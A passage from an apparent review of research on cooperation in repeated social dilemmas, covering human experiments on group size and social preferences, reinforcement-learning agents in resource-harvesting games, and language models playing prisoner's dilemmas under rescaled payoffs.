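People who cooperate until shortly before a known end and then stop are evidently thinking about the future. But SizeBAD doesn't capture everything about the future that affects cooperation. A four-round game has the same SizeBAD as a game with δ = 0.75, since both last four rounds on average, but Dal Bó's students cooperated less in the four-round game.

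### More than two players

In a larger group, Ann has to guess what several people will do, and SizeBAD depends on how she thinks their choices are related. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) studied games in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. Each player earned $20 if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned an extra X dollars, and a player who cooperated while anyone else defected earned X dollars less than by defecting. X was either 9 or 1, and g and ℓ both equal x = X/9. After each round, players learned only whether all the others had cooperated.

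For Grim to be worthwhile, the probability that all N − 1 others also start with Grim must be at least x(1 − δ)/δ. If Ann thinks that the others will all do the same thing, this is SizeBAD whatever the size of the group. If she thinks that each of them independently plays Grim with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p to the power N − 1, so

SizeBAD = [x(1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1)).

With δ = 0.75 and X = $9, the independent SizeBAD is 0.33 for two players and 0.69 for four. With X = $1, it is 0.33 for four players and 0.69 for ten. The researchers chose these values so that the changes in payoffs and group size would exactly offset each other if beliefs are independent. The table shows the percentage of cooperation in the last five of 20 supergames, among 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The last column shows the rate predicted from the independent SizeBAD using the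 pooled two-player data.

| Players | X | SizeBAD, others act alike | SizeBAD, others independent | First round | Later rounds | Predicted, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 37 |
| 4 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 4 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 79.2 | 40.9 | 37 |
| 10 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 35.7 | 18.5 | 16 |

The independent version predicts cooperation well after the first round in three of the four treatments. In the other treatment, with four players and X = $9, players cooperated much less than predicted, perhaps because they almost never saw an attempt succeed. The version that assumes the other players act alike fails because adding players greatly reduced cooperation at both values of X.

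First-round cooperation doesn't fit either version. The two games with an independent SizeBAD of 0.33 should have had similar rates, but 79% cooperated when X was $1 and 50% when it was $9. One possible reason is concern for others. In the four-player game with X = $1, someone who defects while the others cooperate gains $1 and costs each of the three others $10, so even slight concern for them makes defecting unattractive. Boczoń and colleagues found more unconditional cooperators at X = $1 and acknowledge that such preferences may explain part of the difference.

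Some sessions also changed the group size halfway through, with X at $9. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 60%. When pairs became groups of four, habits from the first game kept it high at first, but it fell to 17% by the last supergame.

A further treatment required only two of the four players to cooperate, but each player would rather be one of the two who defected. SizeBAD rises to 1 because cooperating is pointless if too few others do it and unnecessary if enough others do. As predicted, these groups succeeded less often than pairs in which both players had to cooperate (26% against 36%). But they succeeded more often than groups in which all four had to cooperate, which never succeeded even though their SizeBAD is lower.

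In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play in groups of two to nine. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and games ended at random after 60 seconds on average. A player's earnings depended on the share of the others who cooperated. The payoffs when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected and when one person deviated were the same for every group size, so the equilibrium threshold was the same too. For a given share of cooperators, the welfare weight α needed to cooperate in a single round also stayed the same, because a larger group only divides the same total benefit among more people. Yet average cooperation fell steadily from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Neither a weaker incentive in equilibrium nor a higher required α can explain this, so the most likely reason is the difficulty of relying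 on more people.

SizeBAD correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not the levels of cooperation. The computer updated the game every tenth of a second, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9983. With g = ℓ = 1, SizeBAD is then about 0.002 for pairs and 0.45 for groups of nine. At these values, pairs should have cooperated almost all the time, and cooperation is risk dominant even in the largest groups, where hardly anyone sustained it. Part of the discrepancy may arise because people can't react within a tenth of a second. If they take a full second to respond to a defection, the relevant δ is closer to 0.983, and SizeBAD for groups of nine rises to about 0.60. That would help explain the behavior of the large groups but not of the pairs, for whom SizeBAD would still be only 0.02.

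Martínez-Martínez and Normann also raised either g or ℓ to 2. Each change reduced cooperation and made group size matter less. In other sessions, players could choose any degree of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower in these sessions, even though partial cooperation might seem to help cautious people build up trust gradually.

The measure also doesn't account for communication between players. When Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat before each supergame with X = $9, first-round cooperation rose from nearly zero to 99%, and cooperation in later rounds rose to 81%. SizeBAD had not changed, but the players now had good reason to trust each other. Chat had much less effect when the researchers lowered δ to 0.5, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium and cooperating makes sense only if a player is certain that the others will too. Cooperation was then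 30% in the first round and 4% in later rounds.

### Two readings of the same pattern

The formulas for equilibrium, risk dominance and SizeBAD contain g, ℓ and δ but no welfare weight. Cooperation follows these formulas fairly well, which suggests that it is mainly strategic. The last-round experiment mentioned earlier, from *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012), also suggests this.

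Dal Bó and Fréchette favour this reading and cite further evidence for it. Dreber and colleagues compared people's cooperation in repeated games with how much they gave away in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Generous people cooperated more than others only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. When asked about their reasons, most participants said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. Davis and colleagues found no link between cooperation and behaviour in a game that measures trust.

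But a theory in which people do care about cooperating can produce the same pattern. Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, assume that players differ in their taste for cooperation and cannot observe each other's. Each player chooses between always defecting and a strategy like Grim. In equilibrium, everyone whose taste is above some cutoff tries to cooperate, and a player at the cutoff is indifferent, given the share of players above it. The risk of cooperating thus depends on that share, which depends on the payoffs. Kartal and Müller prove that cooperation falls when T rises or S falls, and increases with δ, as it does for selfish players. It is also higher in a population with stronger tastes for cooperation.

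A simple version shows how hard the two readings are to tell apart. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 1 + γ to Ann instead of 1, where γ is her taste for it. Her personal SizeBAD is then

ℓ / ((1 + γ)/(1 − δ) − 1 − g + ℓ),

or 1 if even a certain cooperator would not make Grim worthwhile. With g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, it takes these values:

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No taste for cooperation (γ = 0) | 1 | 0.81 |
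| Strong taste for cooperation (γ = 1) | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Doubling the value of mutual cooperation has the same effect as doubling the expected length of the game. Both kinds of player respond to δ, g and ℓ, so an experimenter who sees only that average cooperation rises with δ can't tell how many players of each kind there are.

Kartal and Müller therefore looked for changes that should make no difference to selfish players. They used this game with δ = 0.5, well below the equilibrium threshold of 0.72, so selfish players should always defect. In one version, 17% cooperated in the first round when both players chose at the same time. When one player moved first, 31% of first movers cooperated, and 62% of second movers cooperated in response to cooperation. When players could chat before every round, 79% cooperated. Moving in turn doesn't change the conditions under which selfish players can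 sustain cooperation in equilibrium. Ghidoni and Suetens also point this out in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*. But moving in turn shows the second mover whether the partner is cooperating, which matters to someone who likes mutual cooperation but fears exploitation.

Inexperience probably doesn't explain why chat increased cooperation. With chat, first-round cooperation was 74% in the first supergame and didn't fall with practice, whereas it dropped by about half when players chose simultaneously without talking. But players who had promised to cooperate may have done so because they disliked breaking their word, rather than from a general taste for cooperation. Kartal and Müller assume that many people dislike lying.

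Chat worked very well for Kartal and Müller's pairs but failed to sustain cooperation in Boczoń and colleagues' groups of four at the same δ. This is somewhat surprising, because selfish players had a better reason to cooperate in the groups of four. But Kartal and Müller's players each had only one partner to rely on and could talk again before every round. In a group of four, one person who doesn't share the taste for cooperating is enough to end cooperation.

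### Evidence that could separate them

The clearest test would hold the game fixed and change only the preferences of the people playing it. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, came close in a series of experiments with 1,074 students in Germany. The payoffs were T = €25, R = €15, P = €10 and S = €0, so g = ℓ = 2. Participants first played a single round and stated how they would respond if the other player cooperated. The researchers classed the 44% who said they would cooperate in return as prosocial and the rest as selfish. They then formed groups, usually of ten, that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed, and told participants which type of group they were in. Participants played 20 repeated games with partners from their own group.

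The equilibrium threshold is 2/3 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.8. The table gives first-round cooperation in percent, averaged over all supergames.

| Condition | SizeBAD for selfish players | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, told the composition | 1 | 72 | 35 | 18 |
| δ = 0.6, not told | 1 | 68 | 46 | 22 |
| δ = 0.8, told the composition | 0.5 | 85 | 67 | 40 |

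At δ = 0.6, a selfish player should defect even when certain that the partner plays Grim, so the 72% in the prosocial groups is hard to reconcile with purely strategic cooperation. Prosocial and selfish participants did about equally well on an intelligence test, so general ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Announcing the groups' composition made little difference, which suggests that people weren't merely responding to the label.

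The results at δ = 0.8 are harder to interpret because cooperation is now an equilibrium for selfish players too. A selfish person in a prosocial group would have good reason to cooperate after meeting a few cooperative partners, so some of the gap between 85% and 40% may come from different experiences and expectations that preferences only set in motion. Raising δ still more than doubled cooperation in the selfish groups. The increase in the prosocial groups was smaller and not statistically significant, though they had less room to increase. These results are consistent with strategy accounting for much of the response to δ and preferences strongly affecting the level of cooperation.

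The mixed groups may explain why earlier researchers found so little sign of social preferences. About half the people in these groups were prosocial, yet at δ = 0.6 first-round cooperation fell to 29% in the last ten supergames. People who cooperate only with cooperators will defect once they have met enough defectors, and then they look like selfish players. At a higher δ, selfish players may cooperate for strategic reasons and look prosocial. A weak correlation between generosity and cooperation in an ordinary mixed group is therefore poor evidence that generosity doesn't matter, as Kölle and colleagues argue against the earlier studies.

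Other tests could change the partner's payoffs but not the player's own g, ℓ or δ. *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) uses a related design, varying how equally mutual cooperation pays the two players in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player has no direct reason to care about the partner's share. But changing that share also changes the partner's incentive to cooperate, so the experimenter would need to know what players expect their partners to do.

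Asking players for those expectations would also allow a more direct comparison. Before the first round, each player could state the probability that the partner will start by cooperating and continue only as long as cooperation is mutual. Selfish players who understand the game should switch from defecting to cooperating when this probability passes SizeBAD. Players with a taste for cooperation should switch at a lower probability, and the stronger their taste in a separate task, the lower that probability should be. If people who cooperate below SizeBAD showed no such taste in that task, mistakes would be a better explanation than preferences.

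## Reinforcement learners in resource games with adjustable scarcity

Experimenters can only estimate how much a person cares about a partner's earnings, but they choose what a reinforcement learner learns to maximise. A reinforcement learner is a program that acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more of it. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. In Q-learning, a common method, the learner keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total future reward from taking action a after observation o. After each step it corrects the estimate:

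new Q(o, a) = Q(o, a) + learning rate × [r + γ × (best Q available next) − Q(o, a)].

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight on reward one step later. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep trying alternatives.

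If an agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects itself, its reward gives no weight to other agents' welfare (α = 0), so any cooperation it learns must come from the incentives in the environment or from imperfect learning. A payoff sweep can then show which environments lead selfish learners to cooperate, and whether a learner misses a policy that would earn it more reward.

Imperfect learning can produce cooperation even where defecting always gives the higher payoff. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-shot game in which a cooperator gives up c to give the other player b. Two identical Q-learners can keep cooperating most of the time if their initial estimates are high enough and they act at random less than 1 − √(c/b) of the time, or about 29% when b = 2 and c = 1. If they act at random more often, this cooperation disappears.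 A selfish learner may therefore cooperate only because it has not tried defecting often enough.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Ann can cooperate by pressing a button, but in most real dilemmas people have to work out how to cooperate and then do it over time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces two video-game-like worlds in which agents have to learn cooperation and defection as whole policies. Two agents move around a grid, each with its own neural network that estimates Q from the part of the grid the agent can see.

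In Gathering, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after a set number of frames. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a removal lasted, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. They measured aggression by dividing the number of beam shots by the time both agents were in play.

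Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When apples reappear very quickly, one agent can't collect them all even when alone, so it gains nothing by removing the other. The effect of removal length is harder to interpret because a longer removal gives the shooter more time alone and makes the victim miss more apples, which probably raises T and lowers S at once.

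In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are close enough, because two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. Leibo and colleagues varied this team bonus and the capture radius. Cooperation, measured by the average number of wolves per capture, rose with both. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

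The result for the team bonus is clearer than the one for the radius. With a larger radius, a second wolf is more likely to be close enough by chance, so the number of wolves per capture could rise even if neither wolf changed its behaviour.

### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

Neither game has a payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues estimated one from play. For Gathering, the procedure was:

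1. Take policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and label them cooperative. Take policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals, and label them defecting.
2. Pick a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, and let them play an episode in each combination, at the apple supply and removal time of interest.
3. Record the rewards. Two cooperative policies give an estimate of R, two defecting policies give P, and a mixed pair gives T and S.
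4. Repeat with other policies until the averages settle.

The result counted as a social dilemma if R was higher than both P and S, 2R was higher than T + S, and either T > R or P > S. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. P exceeds S there because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the bonus and the radius.

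Such an empirical payoff matrix depends on the agents' skill as well as on the environment. If the aggressive agents aim badly, the estimate of T will be too low, even though agents with better aim would gain from defecting. The matrix also covers only two kinds of policy, while a learner can settle on a policy anywhere between them.

### Larger networks and more patient agents

Leibo and colleagues also kept the games fixed and changed the learners.

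| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | more | less |
| Higher discount factor γ | more | more |
| More stored experience to learn from | less | less |

The network result is the most useful one for separating motivation from competence. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. Every agent still maximised only its own reward, so its motivation had not changed. In each game, the larger network made the policy that is harder to learn more common. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but to defect it must track a moving target and aim. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone without attending to its partner, but hunting together requires coordination.

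Someone who tested only Gathering might conclude that more capable agents are more aggressive, but might conclude the opposite from Wolfpack alone. A payoff matrix wouldn't help, because both games can have the matrix of a prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

Agents in Gathering defect more when a higher discount factor gives future rewards more weight, because chasing and shooting a rival takes time and the extra apples come later. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, cooperate more when the future matters more. The difference also arises because the agents choose their actions from what they can currently see, so they can't reward or punish a partner for something it did earlier.

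Geng and colleagues study Q-learners that play a repeated version of the game with cost c and benefit b, and observe both players' previous moves. Mutual cooperation can be stable when γ > c/b if the learners play Grim, and when γ > c/(b − c) if they return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. With b = 5 and c = 1, these thresholds are 0.20 and 0.25. Cooperation can also be stable without any memory of the partner's moves if defection damages the environment. When any defection lowers the next round's benefit from 5 to 2, and mutual cooperation restores it, the threshold is 1/(5 − 2) = 0.33. So patience can favour either cooperation or defection, depending on which leads to higher payoffs later.

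Geng and colleagues also find that smaller batches, meaning fewer interactions per update, help learners escape from mutual defection. This finding isn't directly comparable with the last row of the table, which it seems to contradict, because Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the pool of past experience from which the agents learn, comparing 100,000 steps with a million.

### A commons that recovers through conflict

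Apples in Gathering reappear no matter how quickly the agents collect them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 10% with more than four apples nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could produce restraint when the agent suffered all the losses from overharvesting.

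Twelve selfish agents on a larger map did not learn this at first. They initially moved at random and left plenty of apples. As they got better at finding apples, they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many per episode as they had at the start. After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

The agents had learned to shoot each other, though an experimenter who recorded only the harvest might think they had learned restraint. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence in a game of this type and also attributes the recovery to exclusion. Firing the beam was the measure of defection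 in Gathering, but here more firing went with a larger group harvest. The same action can therefore have different meanings in different environments.

### How much reward must selfish agents share?

Instead of changing the apples, an experimenter can change whose apples count. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let agents exchange rewards under the contracts described earlier for matrix games, in which each keeps a share s of its own reward. The researchers looked for the largest s at which agents that had learned to be selfish would turn to cooperation. They used three environments:

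- In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties, and never regrow once it is bare.
- In Clean Up, seven agents collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and other kinds. Green ones share a larger reward among everyone, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater.

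Willis and colleagues began with one agent and added the others one at a time, with no reward exchange. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five or more. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training the full groups for 9,000 episodes at each step. They started with agents that had learned selfish habits because this makes cooperation harder to reach, so any cooperation that emerges is less likely to depend on a lucky start.

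The table gives the group's total reward near the threshold. The welfare weight α that produces the same incentives is (1 − s)/(6s), because the six other agents equally share what an agent gives away.

| Share kept s | Equivalent α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

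Willis and colleagues set the threshold at the largest s whose total was not significantly worse than the best. This threshold lies between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, so agents had to value another's apple at up to 40% of their own in the first game and up to 50% in the second. In one recording of Clean Up, an agent ended up cleaning full time and collected no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

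Exchanging rewards didn't help in Externality Mushrooms, because the game turned out not to be a dilemma. Eating a green mushroom makes more green mushrooms grow, and everyone benefits when the other agents eat these, so a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that trained in the full group from the start looked selfish because they ate almost only red ones, but this was against their own interest. Apparently the benefit of eating green ones came too late for them to connect it with their own choice.

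#### How reliable are the thresholds?

The difference between the two dilemmas is less certain than the separate ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the total at s = 0.29 counted as significantly worse than the best total (p = 0.06) only because Willis and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.10. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same threshold range as Commons Harvest. They also had only five training runs per environment and tested only a few values of s.

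The order of training is another possible source of error, because agents reached the lower values of s after more episodes and may have improved partly through extra practice. Their starting point also mattered. When Willis and colleagues skipped the gradual build-up and began with agents that had only played alone, the agents also learned to cooperate at values of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. They did not learn to cooperate without any exchange.

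The standard for "cooperative" also depends on what the learners achieved. Even the best groups in Commons Harvest collected less in total than a single agent did alone, so seven agents with a shared reward would have done better if six of them had done nothing. A policy that coordinates all seven well might have a different threshold.

### The same games with a shared reward

At s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal share of the group's total reward, so their interests coincide completely. This creates a common-interest version of the game with the same map, rules and actions. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in nine environments under individual rewards, a common reward, and three mixtures of the two. The table shows six of these environments, and its columns give the welfare weight α that each reward scheme produces.

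| Environment | Source of conflict | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking the other agent's coin earns 1 and costs them 2 | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Taking the last apples stops regrowth | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, with the apples in two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | Apples need a clean river | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
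| Coop Mining | Iron can be mined alone, but gold needs partners | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens triple when given away | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Harvest: Open, agents with a common reward earned more than six times as much as agents with individual rewards. The learning method can therefore find a sustainable policy in this game, so the agents with individual rewards probably scored low because of their incentives rather than because they could not harvest well.

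In Clean Up, agents scored 970 with a common reward and 1,780 when they valued others' rewards at half their own, so the common-reward score is not always a ceiling. If everyone receives the same reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and it can earn as much by idling while others work. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward reduces these problems. A high common-reward score therefore shows that agents can learn to cooperate in an environment, but agents with a low score might still do better under a different reward.

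The score of zero in Clean Up under individual rewards may also reflect difficulty in discovering the benefit of cleaning, not just selfishness. Guo and colleagues' trained agents needed at least three cooperators to clean the river enough for apples to grow, so an agent that tries cleaning alone may never learn that cleaning can increase its reward. Willis and colleagues taught their agents to clean before adding other agents. At the end of the stage without reward exchange, three of the seven agents in one recording still cleaned the river at the start of an episode. The two versions of the game differ in other ways, but this difficulty probably explains some of the gap between 0 and 970.

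How much sharing agents need also depends on the version of the game and the training. Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest α at which agents reached at least 95% of the best score. It was 0.25 in Coop Mining and 0.5 in Clean Up, but Harvest: Open required a fully common reward. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, 0.4 was enough. The two harvest games have different thresholds despite sharing the same basic dilemma, so a threshold from one can't simply be applied to the other.

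More restraint isn't always better for the group either. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with an extra incentive to let others earn more than themselves. In Harvest: Open, these agents showed more restraint, leaving about 38 apples on the map, compared with 24 for agents with a common reward. But they earned 255 in total, compared with 420, because the apples they left for others sometimes went uncollected.

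### When the payoffs change during training

All these experiments keep the payoffs fixed while an agent learns, or change them in a few deliberate steps. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the scale of the rewards throughout training. The rewards grew to five times their original size in one condition, shrank to about 2% of it in another, grew in steps in a third, and rose and fell repeatedly in a fourth. All agents' rewards changed in the same way, so the ratios g and ℓ stayed the same in the prisoner's dilemma.

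Rescaling the payoffs did not affect ordinary selfish learners, because their algorithm subtracts the average return in each round of training and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any common scale or shift. Without this normalization, larger rewards would produce larger updates, and an experimenter could mistake a change in learning for a response to incentives. In Han and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rescaling alone changed language models' cooperation.

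Agents that reward each other for cooperating are more sensitive. In one existing method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators then each receive R + 2x, while a defector facing a cooperator receives T − x and the cooperator receives S + x. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent does, when

x ≥ (T − R)/3 and x ≥ P − S.

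Altmann and colleagues used T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so a token worth 1 is just enough to offset the gain from defecting. If all the payoffs become ten times as large, the token must be worth 10. In the experiments, MATE lost much of its cooperation under almost every schedule of payoff changes, although the underlying dilemma stayed the same.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, uses the difference between the agents' rewards in place of a fixed token. When one agent exploits another, the adjustment gives the defector S and the cooperator T. Because the adjustment grows and shrinks with the payoffs, DRIVE maintained cooperation under three of the schedules. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped when the rewards came close to zero and then recovered. The exchange leads agents to cooperate by changing their incentives. It works only if they report their rewards honestly, because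 a defector that doesn't report its reward avoids the penalty and keeps T.

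## Language models under changed payoffs and horizons

Rescaling rewards made no difference to selfish reinforcement learners because their algorithm divides out any common scale. Language models have no such step. They receive payoffs as text, in which 0.02 and 2,000 are different strings, and their training data probably includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. If a model cooperates less when an experimenter raises the temptation payoff T, it might be reacting to the new incentive or just to the new number. Experimenters can help separate these explanations by changing the numbers without changing the incentives, for example by rescaling all the payoffs.

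### Multiplying every payoff

Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Their prompt describes a criminal interrogation and gives the payoffs as penalties to minimise. When the factor is 1, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. With penalties counted as negative payoffs, g is 0.5 and ℓ is 1 for every factor.

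Two copies of the same model played ten rounds and knew the number of rounds in advance. The researchers also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", but not what the other player had been told. They ran ten games for every combination of five models, ten scales, five languages and four persona pairings, for a total of 10,000 games. The table gives the lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales, in percent.

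| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference | As the scale rises, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 | dips below a scale of 1, then recovers |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 | falls slightly |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 | stays high |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 | rises, then levels off |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 | goes from mostly absent to nearly constant |

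Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large that gap would be. For every model, shuffling rarely or never produced a gap as large as the real one. Most of the change happened at scales of 1 or below, and the models followed no common pattern from 1 to 1,000.

Averaging the five models hides much of this variation, because some models cooperate more at scales where others cooperate less. The average varies by only 15 percentage points across the scales, while three of the individual models vary by more. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models.

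### When "selfish" players cooperate more

This table shows how much more the models cooperated, in percentage points, when given a cooperative persona rather than a selfish one.

| Model | No penalty above 1 (scales 0.01 and 0.1) | Larger penalties (the other eight scales) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
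| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 did so at the larger scales too. Han and colleagues suggest that differences in how companies train their models may be partly responsible, but their data don't establish a cause.

The models may have read the penalties as rewards. At a scale of 1, a player who makes this mistake thinks that Option B, the cooperative choice, earns 10 if the other player chooses A and 2 if the other player chooses B, while Option A earns 6 and 0 in the same cases. Option B then looks better whatever the other player does, although both players seem to do better if both choose A than if both choose B. The misread game is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped. A selfish player would choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and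 a cooperative player would choose A.

Penalties are easy to misread as rewards. In an earlier paper on rescaling, Huynh and colleagues list the same numbers as T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which is right if the numbers are rewards, but they also label Option B as cooperation, which is right only if the numbers are penalties. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but ask the player to maximise its reward. If misreading explains the reversal, the reversal should be strongest in those two languages and disappear when the payoffs are points to be earned. Han and colleagues confirmed that the recorded scores matched the payoff table, but they did not test whether the models understood the table.

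Whatever the cause, average cooperation rates are a poor guide to these models' motives. At the smallest scales, Qwen3's cooperation rates with the two personas differed by 91 points, so it cooperated at least 91% of the time with one and at most 9% with the other. Its overall rate, which stayed between 40% and 50% as scale changed, could be mistaken for indecision.

### An experiment in which scale made no difference

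Kundu and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 3 and by 10, and saw no qualitative change in behaviour. The models played a single round for points, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, after learning how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. The payoff tests used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B.

They then made cooperation more valuable by giving each player 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other player cooperated. This time the models responded, in a way that a simple calculation predicts. Suppose the stranger makes the same choice as Ann with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating earns her s × R on average, since S is 0, and defecting earns her 1, so she should cooperate when s is at least 1/R.

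| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Similarity needed |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 30, 20, 10, 0 | 10/20 = 50% |
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 1/9 = 11% |

With the original payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B began cooperating every time once similarity reached a level somewhere between 60% and 80%. With the extra points, they cooperated nearly every time from 10–30% similarity upwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 also started cooperating at lower similarity, but still stopped when similarity was very high. GPT-5.4 mini always defected.

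A model that cared about the other player would also respond to the extra points. With the original payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so cooperation requires a welfare weight α of 0.5. With 7 extra points, the other player gets 9, so an α of 0.11 is enough. These thresholds are the same as the similarity thresholds, so the payoffs alone can't separate the two motives. But an altruist has no reason to care how similar the other player is, and these models' cooperation still depended on similarity.

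Rescaling mattered in Han and colleagues' experiment but not in Kundu and colleagues', partly because the two hardly overlap. Kundu and colleagues only increased the payoffs, whereas Han and colleagues found most of the change at scales of 1 or below. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both rescaling tests, and its cooperation varied by only 8 points in Han and colleagues' larger experiment. Kundu and colleagues' test took ten samples per decision, and its standard errors were often around 15 points, so it could not have detected an effect of that size. Grok 4.20, the most sensitive model, took part in Kundu and colleagues' main experiment but not in their payoff tests.

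Reasoning may also play a part. Kundu and colleagues asked their models to think step by step. Han and colleagues report about 80,000 output tokens for a model's 40,000 decisions, or two each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), so their models answered with little more than the name of an option. A model that works out expected payoffs can cancel a common factor, while one that answers immediately has to respond to the numbers without that calculation. However, Gemini 3 Flash responded to similarity in much the same way when Kundu and colleagues had it answer without reasoning. They didn't test it without reasoning on rescaled payoffs.

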